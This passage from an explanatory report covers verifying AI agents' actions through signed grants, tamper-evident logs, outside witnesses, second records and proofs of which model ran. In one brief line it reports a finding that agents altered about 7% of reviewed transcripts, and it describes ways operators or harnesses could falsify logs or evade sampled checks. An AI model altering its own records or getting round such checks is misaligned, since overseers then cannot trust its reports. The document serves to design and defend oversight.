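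The record is weak evidence because the operator's software writes it, and that software could log a click that never happened. Zhao turns this into a short proof. Two histories can have identical records even though a person approved the action in one and nobody did in the other. Any method that reads only those records must give the same verdict in both, so it cannot reliably confirm that a person approved.

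A click on "Continue" may also not show which payment the person approved, but a grant can name the exact recipient and amount. In an example from *Agent Authorization*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a person approves the purchase of a $150 rabbit. The signed approval includes the hash of the shop's checkout, so it cannot authorise a different rabbit or a higher price.

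Neither a click nor a grant shows that the person understood what she was approving. Grants can at least reduce interruptions. For example, a buyer could approve 15 named invoices at once, and each payment would still have to match one of them.

### Fixing the rule and the model in advance

Usage rules are often promises that operators write themselves. The software firm might promise all its customers that the agent never pays a company the firm owns. If the firm keeps the only authoritative copy of that promise, it could add an exception after a customer discovers such a payment.

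To prevent this, the firm can publish a commitment before the agent starts work:

$$C = H(\text{policy text} \,\|\, \text{version} \,\|\, \text{start time} \,\|\, H(\text{weights}) \,\|\, r).$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, the double bars join the pieces of data in an agreed format, and $r$ is a long random number that hides the contents. The weights are the numbers inside the AI model that training sets. In a dispute, the firm reveals the policy, the hash of the weights and the other inputs. If the grant includes $C$ and each payment order includes the hash of the grant, every order identifies one exact version of the policy.

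The firm could still publish two commitments, one to a strict policy and one to a lax policy, and later open whichever suits it, since either would pass the check. The parties therefore need to agree on a single place to publish commitments, such as a shared ledger, and on a rule that the latest entry before a payment applies. A commitment also doesn't make a vague policy any clearer.

A firm can publish a hash of a model's weights to commit to using that model without revealing the weights. To show which model ran, someone has to repeat the computation, check a cryptographic proof about it, or rely on a statement from trusted hardware. A firm that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have the weights, so the model's developer would have to publish the hash.

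The weights also leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. The firm could keep the same model and change the agent's instructions from "pay only listed suppliers" to "prefer listed suppliers". Zhao's check on whether a deployed agent matches its documentation therefore covers the model, its tool descriptions, and controls such as approval steps. A useful commitment would cover all of these and the agent's written instructions.

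### How far the standards have come

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, July 2026), an IETF draft, describes how agents could use existing security standards. The most important is OAuth, which lets a person allow an app to read his calendar without giving it his password. An authorisation server issues an access token that identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the scope of the permission. The service that receives the token can check it directly if it is signed, or query the server about a token it cannot read.

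An access token usually covers many transactions, so a thief who found one in a log file could use it to start a new payment for a larger amount. The draft therefore recommends exchanging it, inside a service, for a short-lived token tied to a single transaction and its details, such as the amount. The draft also forbids agents from treating a click in their own interface as sufficient authorisation.

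At the July meeting, several participants supported the proposal and one objected that it mixed up definitions. An IETF working group has since adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own, AIMS, dated September 2026. AIMS is still a work in progress and creates no legal duties. Zhao points out two gaps that matter for proving a breach. AIMS lets each organisation choose the form of its policy, and its minimum audit record includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log entry could therefore record that the server allowed a payment but not that it was for $900.

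Payments have a more specialised design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced on 16 September 2025, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. Today's payment systems assume that a person is present at checkout, according to Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. In April 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) reported that Google had given AP2 to the alliance. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's working group on agent payments, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

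AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls its signed permissions "mandates." When nobody will be present at the purchase, the person signs an "open" mandate in advance, containing the limits and the agent's public key. The signing screen must run without a language model. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a specific purchase, and the merchant and the payment provider check it against the open one with ordinary, predictable code. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute.

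The limits listed in AP2's *Payment Mandate* fit the purchasing agent well, including permitted payees, a range for the amount, a total budget and conditions for reusing a mandate. Version 0.2 does not cover how one agent passes a mandate to another or how disputes are settled. It also lets a single company play several or all of the roles. If the software firm ran both the agent and the payment provider, it would be checking its own agent's payments, which is what the manufacturer most needs to avoid.

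### Do exact rules miss what matters most?

The manufacturer's aim is to stop people from wasting or stealing its money, but a dishonest buyer can do both without breaking any exact rule. He could agree with supplier 14 on a $480 invoice for bearings worth $200 and share the difference. The payee is on the list and the amount is under the limit. Penalties for paying unlisted payees might even make this fraud relatively more attractive.

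The usual reply is that narrow permissions leave less to judge. Limits prevent one bad decision from sending the whole bank balance to a stranger. A fraud over the long weekend would need the help of a listed supplier and could involve at most $30,000. The manufacturer could also put a price list in the grant, so that buying the overpriced bearings would break an exact rule. On Tuesday, a reviewer would have at most 60 payments to check, each with a known recipient, amount and invoice, and would mainly have to judge whether the factory needed the goods.

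This reply is persuasive for the purchasing agent, but someone still has to choose the limits. South and colleagues propose translating ordinary-language instructions into access rules that people can inspect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) warns that choosing the scope of a permission may depend on an AI model, although cryptography can stop later agents from widening that scope. If a model translates "keep the factory running" into permission to pay anyone up to $50,000, every later signature check will pass. A person can catch that mistake by reading the grant on Friday, which is much easier than watching the agent until Tuesday. Narrow limits also prevent emergency purchases such as the spare cooling pump.

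The reply is much weaker for AI systems whose harmful output is text. A chat assistant that drafts a letter for a fraudster makes no payment, and limits on the length or number of its messages would barely affect the fraud. A person or an AI judge has to read the letter and decide what it is for. The parties can use commitments to fix the text, the judge and the judge's instructions beforehand, but if the judge gets the verdict wrong, the penalty will be wrong too.

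## What can a tamper-evident log prove, and what can it not?

A signed order for $900 proves that the purchasing agent broke its rule, but only if somebody still has the order. The software firm's computers run the agent and also store the file that records what it did. An employee who wants to hide the order can delete its entry from that file.

A tamper-evident log is a record whose later alteration or deletion can be detected by checking it against a value kept elsewhere. Cryptography can only reveal a deletion, not prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot overwrite what it has written, such as a write-once disk or a printer.

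### Chaining the entries together

The simplest design puts a hash of everything so far into each new step. Write $e_k$ for the log's $k$-th entry and $h_k$ for the log's fingerprint after that entry:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, e_k).$$

Suppose entry 12 records the $900 payment and the log has 58 entries by Monday night. If the employee changes 900 to 450, $h_{12}$ changes, and so does every later hash through $h_{58}$, because each hash depends on the one before it. Anyone who wrote down $h_{58}$ on Monday night can recompute the chain on Tuesday and see the mismatch. Deleting an entry or swapping two has the same effect.

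The employee can recompute the chain as well. Replacing the 47 hashes from $h_{12}$ onward takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second and produces a valid chain with a false entry. Someone who received the whole chain from the firm on Tuesday therefore cannot tell from it whether an entry was changed. To detect a change, they need a hash that the firm cannot alter, and a single 32-byte hash is enough to check every entry before it.

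### Proving one entry in a million

Checking entry 12 against $h_{58}$ requires all the entries in between. In a long log, this is slow and shows the auditor many entries unrelated to the dispute. A Merkle tree solves both problems.

To build the tree, the logging software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. A log of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) entries takes 20 rounds. To prove that entry 12 is in the log, the firm supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of 20 hashes, one from each round, and takes up 640 bytes. The auditor hashes the entry, joins the result to the first supplied hash and hashes the pair, then does the same with each remaining hash in turn. If the final result equals the root she already holds, the entry was in the log.

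One of those hashes is the fingerprint of the neighbouring entry. Each entry therefore needs a long random number, as a commitment does, so that the auditor can't guess its contents from the fingerprint.

A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the log had four entries on Sunday night and the bank stored their root, $R_4$. By Monday night there are six entries, and the new root is

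$$R_6 = H\big(R_4 \,\|\, H(H(e_5)\,\|\,H(e_6))\big).$$

The firm sends the bank $R_6$ and the single hash that covers entries 5 and 6. The bank combines that hash with its stored $R_4$. If the result is $R_6$, the first four entries have not changed since Sunday. If the firm had altered one of them, it could not feasibly have found a hash that combines with $R_4$ to give $R_6$. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but a log of 1,048,576 entries never needs more than 21.

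### Keys that disappear after use

An intruder who breaks into the logging machine on Sunday finds whatever secret key the machine uses to authenticate its log. With an ordinary key he could rewrite Saturday's entries and authenticate the new version. Schneier and Kelsey deal with this by changing the key after every entry:

1. Before the log starts, the logging machine shares a secret starting key, $A_0$, with a trusted machine, which here could belong to the manufacturer.
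2. For entry $j$, the logging machine extends the hash chain and computes a code from the latest hash and the key $A_j$. Only someone with $A_j$ can compute this code.
3. The machine then calculates the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and erases $A_j$.

If the intruder takes over after entry 40, he finds $A_{41}$. He can compute every later key from it but cannot run the hash function backwards to $A_{40}$, so he cannot forge a replacement for entry 12. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward integrity. The manufacturer kept $A_0$, so it can compute all the keys and check all the codes.

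The intruder could still delete entries 30 to 40 and hand over the first 29, which would all pass the check. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, a properly finished log therefore ends with a closing entry. To put one in position 30, the intruder would need $A_{30}$, which no longer exists on the machine. If the closing entry is missing or invalid, the manufacturer knows that the log is incomplete.

This does not protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Erasing keys protects an honest software firm against a later intruder, but we also need to protect the manufacturer against a dishonest firm. The firm has $A_0$ when the log starts, so it could keep a copy and rewrite the entire weekend's log. The manufacturer also has $A_0$ and could forge entries itself, so the codes would not convince a court. Digital signatures can fix this last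 problem, since the manufacturer can check them without being able to make them.

Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They note that a machine with a constant, reliable connection could simply send each new entry to the trusted machine immediately. A purchasing agent has to be online to pay anyone, so it can usually do this.

### Someone else has to hold the fingerprint

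A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores the log's latest fingerprint or keeps its own record. If the bank receives a signed fingerprint after every payment, the firm can no longer change Saturday's entries undetected on Sunday night.

Witnesses also catch an operator that keeps two logs. Suppose the firm shows the manufacturer a log in which entry 12 is a $450 payment to supplier 14, and shows its own accountants one with the true $900 payment. Each log is a valid chain. But if each reader keeps the firm's signed hash of entry 12 and they compare the two, they will see that the firm signed different hashes for the same entry. An honest firm would never do that, so the two signatures prove misconduct even before anyone knows which log is true.

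Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder for AI agents and measured what each layer contributes. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often their checking program detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With fingerprints posted to a public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
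| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. The bottom row matters most when the operator is dishonest. The first three rows describe someone who alters an entry but leaves the stored hashes alone. An operator with full control would rebuild all the hashes, which amounts to presenting a second version of the log.

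The recorder adds little overhead. It took a median of 48 microseconds to record each event and used 512 bytes to store it, compared with 272 for a plain log. Every 100 events, it also took roughly 30 milliseconds to prepare a fingerprint for the ledger. These figures come mostly from synthetic activity on one machine, with a check on 38 events from real coding agents.

Posting the fingerprints costs more than computing them, and the price depends heavily on the ledger. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues project a cost of $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, posting a fingerprint after each of the agent's 60 payments over the long weekend would cost about $413 on Ethereum or 14 cents on the cheaper network. Larger batches cost less but leave recent entries exposed for longer. With batches of 1,000 and one event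 a second, an intruder could rewrite up to about 17 minutes of entries before their fingerprint is posted.

A public ledger is useful mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral witness. The manufacturer and the software firm have a contract, so they could name the bank or a timestamping service as the witness. Either would hold only a fingerprint of the log. If the firm loses the log, the fingerprint can prove that it existed but cannot restore its contents. The firm could also delay sending fingerprints, so someone has to check that they arrive on time.

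### Both sides keep a record

Witnesses can do more if the sender and receiver both log each message. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes such a system for networks of computers with different owners. If the purchasing agent and the bank used it, the agent would log each payment order before sending it and attach a signed fingerprint of its log. The bank would log the order's arrival and return a signed fingerprint of its own log. The agent could not later deny the order, because the bank would have the agent's signature on a log that contains it. The agent also could not invent an order, because it would lack the bank's signed reply.

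Each computer also has witnesses, which collect its signed fingerprints from every computer it deals with. They regularly require it to supply all the log entries between the oldest fingerprint and the newest, which must form one chain that contains every fingerprint in between. The witnesses then replay the recorded inputs through a correct copy of the software and compare its outputs with the recorded ones.

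PeerReview distinguishes between exposed and suspected computers. A computer is exposed when a witness holds proof of its misconduct that anyone can check, and a correctly working computer is never exposed. A computer that fails to answer is only suspected, since its network connection may be down, and it can clear itself by replying. An automatic penalty could safely follow exposure, but penalizing suspected computers would also punish honest operators with bad connections.

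The overhead, measured on 2007 hardware, came mainly from signatures and replays. Signing added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request. File servers that each checked two others handled about a third of their normal load, but they came close to full speed during short bursts if they postponed the checks. In an email system, five witnesses per computer raised average network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits a second. This overhead would be negligible for an agent that makes 20 payments a day.

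Replay is the harder requirement for an AI agent to meet. PeerReview needs software that always produces the same output from the same input, and a language model on a busy shared server often does not. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system with the same problem, which assigns responsibility for accidents involving several AI agents. The system gets exact replays only when the model weights are fixed and the server runs one replay at a time and nothing else. For models that another company hosts, it repeats the run and reports a statistical estimate. The bank's check of an amount against a limit can be replayed exactly, so proving a breach of the spending rule does not require replaying the model.

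PeerReview also cannot detect a message that the agent and a supplier both hide, provided neither changes its behaviour toward any honest party. It cannot verify that inputs are true either. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A supplier's false invoice would likewise be logged exactly as it was received.

### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

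A log has integrity if its entries are unchanged, and completeness if it contains every event it should. Hash chains, Merkle trees and stored fingerprints protect integrity but not completeness. If the agent's software never writes down Sunday's $900 payment, the chain has no broken link and the witness holds a correct fingerprint of an incomplete log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not attempt to guarantee completeness.

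Missing entries affect the verdict in Zhao's email example, where a firm promises that its agent had an approved grant for every email with an attachment that it sent outside the firm in March 2026. Three records are relevant: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass. Zhao then considers five situations.

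| What the auditor has | What it settles |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | Nothing about March, because settings show what could happen |
| One email for which all three logs agree | That email followed the rule |
| An email with a click in the chat window and no grant in a complete server log | That email broke the rule, so the promise is false |
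| An email with no recorded grant, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecided |
| A signed and chained agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | The fourth email is undecided |

A hash chain seems well suited to the fifth situation, yet the agent's log passes every check. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To find out which happened, the auditor needs another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it.

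The email with a click but no grant is enough to disprove the whole promise. Nothing in the agent's log can confirm the promise, for the same reason that a logged click cannot confirm an approval. If the agent sent one more email without approval and its software left that email out, the log would be the same as if the firm had complied all month. Signing the log or giving its fingerprint to a witness would not reveal the omission, because the missing email affects neither the signature nor the fingerprint.

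The proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and outside the control of the party under audit. In Zhao's case, other teams at the same software firm run the gateway and the grant server, which may be enough to check the team that runs the agent. A manufacturer that suspects the whole software firm needs a record from outside the firm.

The bank already keeps a second record of payments. Every payment from the manufacturer's account passes through the bank, so its records can confirm that no payment exceeded $500, even if the agent's log cannot be trusted. They cannot show what the agent read before it paid, or whether a buyer asked it to split an order. The manufacturer depends on the firm's log for that information unless it arranges a second record of the agent's messages.

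### Testing a second record

In the preprint *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified an agent harness called aider to write false logs. A harness is the software that runs an agent by passing messages between the AI model and its tools, and it usually writes the log as well. In 14 runs, aider left one of the model's replies out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. It also kept a hash chain over the log. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because the log was already false when the harness hashed it.

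Comparing the log with a separate ledger kept outside the harness exposed all 28. One part of the ledger recorded every message between the harness and the model, and another recorded the programs the agent started and the files it changed. Ledger entries missing from the log were omissions, and log entries with no match in the ledger were inventions or alterations.

Those 28 runs were an easy test because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before producing any logs, then altered single entries in 66 logs. The comparison found 64 of the alterations. The check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

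In an earlier test, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it allowed only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these errors came from one harmless feature of how the harnesses end a run. After the researchers added exceptions for what they had seen, the comparison flagged only one. A new type of log would probably need a trial period before a mismatch could safely trigger an automatic penalty.

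The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single request, but it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one, affected 19 of the harness's 28 logs in one set of runs, even though the logs looked complete.

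Readers could not reliably identify altered logs without a second record. Dai and colleagues showed AI models altered and unaltered logs without the ledger. The most reliable model caught 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered ones. Another model caught 85% but wrongly suspected 42%. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

It also matters where the second record is made. In one experiment, the harness changed failed software tests to passes before either the model or the log received the results. The ledger's copy of the model's messages therefore contained the same false results. The other part of the ledger had recorded how the test program actually ended, and it exposed all 11 of them. For the purchasing agent, this favours relying on the bank's record of payments over that of the AI model's provider, which sees only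 what the firm's software sends to the model.

An attacker who knew the comparison rules found one gap. The check accepted a genuine sentence copied to a second place in the log, because the ledger contained that sentence. All 35 such attempts succeeded. After the researchers allowed each ledger entry to match only once, all 50 new attempts failed. Serial numbers on payment orders close the same gap.

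The operator in these experiments was honest and ran the ledger itself. A dishonest operator could falsify both records so that they match. To partly address this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls and found them byte-for-byte identical to the ledger's. An outside company can therefore hold a usable second record, provided it keeps such copies and agrees to release them. The experiments covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they do not show how well the comparison would work over a long weekend. The stored ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it was used to check, though Dai and colleagues say 1.08 times would be enough.

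Second records of this kind are rare. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Three keep a log that only allows new entries to be added, but the framework's own software writes it.

The agent itself may tamper with the log. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. The program that writes the log should therefore run where neither the agent nor the operator can change the program. Hardware that signs records might make this possible on the operator's own machine, if the hardware is trustworthy.

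### Making gaps visible

A log can be built so that an auditor can detect missing entries. In Du and Chen's system, every command between agents contains the hashes of the messages it acts on. If a payment order cites a buyer's request that is missing from the log, the auditor can tell which message is gone. Destroying evidence then leads to a finding of uncertainty, attributed to whoever wrote the missing message, whereas with an ordinary log it might have led to an acquittal.

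A missing message leaves a gap in the log only if someone cited it. An instruction that reached the agent by telephone, or through a file that the system does not track, leaves no gap. Du and Chen also assume that nobody steals a signing key, so that a signature always shows who acted. Uncertainty alone does little to deter a dishonest operator, so the contract has to penalize the missing record itself.

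### The public logs behind secure websites

The best-known tamper-evident logs protect web browsing. When a browser opens a secure page, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. Almost any authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for almost any site, so a careless authority can let someone impersonate a bank. Before public logs existed, the bank might never have learned of the false certificate.

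Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers specified in 2013, puts certificates into public logs built on Merkle trees. Website owners can search the logs for certificates issued for their domains. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. A subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it in what Symantec described as a test. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs. After an investigation, Google and Mozilla decided to stop trusting certificates from Symantec's existing systems. Symantec sold the business in 2017, and Google finished removing that trust from Chrome in October 2018.

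A company that sells certificates is unlikely to survive losing the browsers' trust. People at Google and Mozilla decided to impose this penalty on Symantec after weighing the evidence for months. The logs supplied evidence that Symantec could not withdraw, and they were useful because outsiders with a reason to look were reading them.

Certificate Transparency also addresses missing entries. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued public certificates that lack signed receipts from recognised logs. A certificate authority can still leave a certificate out of the logs, but the certificate is then of little use against Chrome users. The receipt is the log operator's promise to add the certificate within a set time, so someone still has to check that the operator did so.

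The manufacturer could do the same by telling its bank to refuse any order that lacks a witness's receipt. Every payment the agent made from that account would then leave a record of the order outside the firm. But if the witness went down, all payments would stop until somebody fixed it, possibly for the whole weekend.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. After a revision in July 2026, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or product, and ordinary purchasing does not obviously qualify.

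Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection. Zhao adds that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. An international standard on AI logging reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval in September. For now, a manufacturer that wants a second record has to ask for it in the contract and name the bank or another outsider to write it.

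## How can a breach be found when nobody reads the record?

A second record deters nobody if it goes unread, but a program can check it when the rules are exact. At midnight on Monday, a short script can compare the weekend's 60 payments with the limits and the supplier list in well under a second. The script has to run somewhere the software firm can't switch it off, such as at the bank.

The rule that only the approved model may choose purchases is much harder to check. An order for bearings looks the same whether the approved model chose it or the firm ran a cheaper one instead. The firm can attach a proof to every result showing that the approved model produced it, an outsider can re-run a random sample, or the parties can accept every result unless somebody disputes it within a set time. Proofs take the most computation, and a dispute procedure takes very little until someone uses it.

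### A proof for every result

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Suppose the manufacturer's insurer wants to know that no payment exceeded $500, but the manufacturer wants to keep its prices secret. The manufacturer publishes a commitment to each order and proves that the amount inside, $a$ whole dollars, lies between 0 and 500. One method writes both $a$ and $500-a$ with nine binary digits:

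$$a=\sum_{i=0}^{8}2^i b_i,\qquad 500-a=\sum_{i=0}^{8}2^i c_i,\qquad b_i(1-b_i)=c_i(1-c_i)=0.$$

The last equations force every digit to be 0 or 1, and nine such digits can express only the numbers from 0 to 511. A $480 payment passes because 480 and 500 − 480 = 20 are both in that range, while a $900 payment fails because 900 and 500 − 900 = −400 are both outside it. The proof shows that suitable digits exist without revealing them. A similar proof can show that the payee is in a Merkle tree of approved suppliers without revealing its position. Both proofs cover only orders that somebody committed to, so they can't reveal that an order is missing from the record.

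Proving which model ran takes far more work, because the statement covers billions of calculations. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes it as

$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $W$ is the model's weights, $x$ the prompt, $r$ a seed that fixes the model's random choices, and $y$ the reply. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights once. Each proof then shows that those weights turned this prompt and seed into this reply. If the software firm could pick the seed, it could try one after another until the agent chose the supplier it preferred, so Solberg derives the seed from a number the client supplies. The prompt has to include the instructions the parties agreed on, or the firm could change those instead.

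Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding up the terms. Sumcheck treats the terms as the values of a polynomial $f$ at every combination of $n$ zeros and ones, and checks whether their sum equals the claimed total $v$.

1. The prover adds up the terms with the first variable left open. This gives a polynomial $g_1$ in that one variable, which the prover sends to the verifier.
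2. The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=v$, then picks a random number $r_1$ and sends it back.
3. The prover now has to show that the terms with the first variable set to $r_1$ add up to $g_1(r_1)$. That sum has half as many terms, and the two repeat the procedure on it.

A sum of 1,048,576 terms takes 20 rounds. The verifier then checks a single value of $f$ against the commitments. A prover that starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial, which can match the true one at only a few points because both have low degree. Solberg draws the random numbers from about $2^{124}$ possibilities, so a false polynomial has almost no chance of passing. For steps that are not sums, the prover shows that each input appears with its output in a fixed table.

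Proofs take a lot of computation because they must account for every intermediate number the model computes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the computing requirements that developers report. The company Polyhedra (2025) claimed about 150 seconds a token for an 8-billion-parameter model, where a token is a word or part of one. Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its speed as about 110 tokens a second. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from this model.

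| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hardware | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | about 150 s | one CPU core | Polyhedra |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.69 to 0.94 s | CPU servers | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 0.39 s | one A100 GPU | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.023 s | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Solberg |
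| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 s | one H100 GPU | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 0.009 s | one H100 GPU | Help Net Security |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the systems differ in security level, number format and input length, and Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token. Attestable's figure comes from its own blog, and the company has not published its code.

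Proving still takes much more computing time than running the model. FlashProve needs roughly 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software. The price can still be modest. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so if the purchasing agent made 30 such requests for each of its 60 payments, the proofs for the whole weekend would cost about $115.

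The main obstacle is that these proofs cover a different version of the model from the one providers normally run. A proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic, while ordinary serving uses rounded decimals. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with FlashProve's whole-number model, and none matched that model's first choice of token at every position. The software firm would therefore have to serve the whole-number version. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the likeliest token at 86.3% of positions. The difference is probably less serious than that figure suggests, because on two Qwen3 models the whole-number version scored within 1.7 points of the original on a test of general knowledge and one of school mathematics.

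Each system also has limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and does not support random sampling. A purchasing agent's invoices and emails would soon exceed that token limit. Sable covers replies with up to 16,384 tokens of context, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. A valid proof from either system shows only that the approved model chose the payment, so the model may still have misread the invoice.

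### Re-running a random sample

The idea of checking an agent by running it again dates from the 1990s, when researchers expected "mobile agents", programs that would travel between companies' computers to compare prices and sign contracts. A dishonest host could tamper with the visiting program. *Security of mobile agents*, by Zwierko and Kotulski, describes Giovanni Vigna's method for detecting this, called cryptographic traces. Each host kept a trace of the steps the agent executed, with signatures on any data from outside the program, and submitted a hash of the trace. The agent's owner could later request the trace and repeat the steps to check them.

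Zwierko and Kotulski list two drawbacks, the size of the traces and the fact that owners checked only when a result looked suspicious. A $480 order from the wrong model does not look suspicious. Picking results at random removes the need for suspicion, and it also cuts the work. If an outsider re-runs a share $c$ of all results, the chance of catching at least one of $m$ breaches is

$$1-(1-c)^m.$$

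If the outsider checks 1% of requests, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 breaches, and a 95% chance with 299. A firm that substitutes a cheaper model for thousands of requests is almost certain to get caught, but a firm that does so once, for one valuable order, has a 99% chance of escaping. To deter a single breach, the penalty has to be very large or the outsider has to check valuable orders more often.

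The firm must not know in advance which results will be checked. It should first publish a fingerprint of all its results, and someone else should then supply the random number that selects the sample. If the firm knew the selection before publishing the fingerprint, it would run the approved model only for the selected results. Deriving the selection from the fingerprint alone would be nearly as bad. With 100 breaches, the sample misses all of them 37% of the time, so the firm could keep altering some harmless entry and recomputing the fingerprint until the sample contained no breaches, which would take about three tries on average.

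Re-running 1% of the results adds about 1% to the computing bill, whereas proving every result would multiply the bill at least fortyfold. But the outsider needs the model's weights to re-run anything, and the developer of a secret model will not hand them over. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work further by sampling within a single result. The provider commits to every intermediate value, then reveals only the values and weights along sampled paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388.3 seconds. A sampled path should readily expose a provider that ran another model throughout, since nearly every value would be wrong, but it could miss a change to a few values.

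### Why two honest runs can differ

Re-running assumes that the same input gives the same output, but with language models it often does not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order depends on the chip, its software and how many requests the server handles at once.

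These differences usually don't change the output, because the most likely next token leads by a wide margin. Occasionally two tokens nearly tie, and a tiny difference decides which one is chosen. If the agent then writes "supplier 15" where the first run wrote "supplier 14", everything after that point may differ too. *MarginGate* (2026) found that such flips are rare and happen only when two tokens nearly tie. On Llama-3.1-8B, it restored identical outputs by checking only the 18.56% of steps where the top two tokens were close.

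One remedy is to remove the differences. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted calculation routines that give the same result however many requests they handle together, which means writing and maintaining new code. *Vosti* (2026) goes further and requires identical bits however the server schedules the request, and it reports speeds comparable to production systems when the work is mostly generating text. *EigenAI* (2026) depends on such exactness because it settles disputes by testing whether two outputs are equal, so a single differing bit would make an honest provider look dishonest. Exactness is practical when one company controls the hardware and software, but much harder when a manufacturer wants to compare several providers that run different chips.

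The other remedy is to accept small differences. The verifier measures how much honest runs differ, then chooses a threshold that honest runs stay under and a substituted model exceeds.

- *TOPLOC* compares compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate values, which take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and never raised a false alarm, on several types of GPU.
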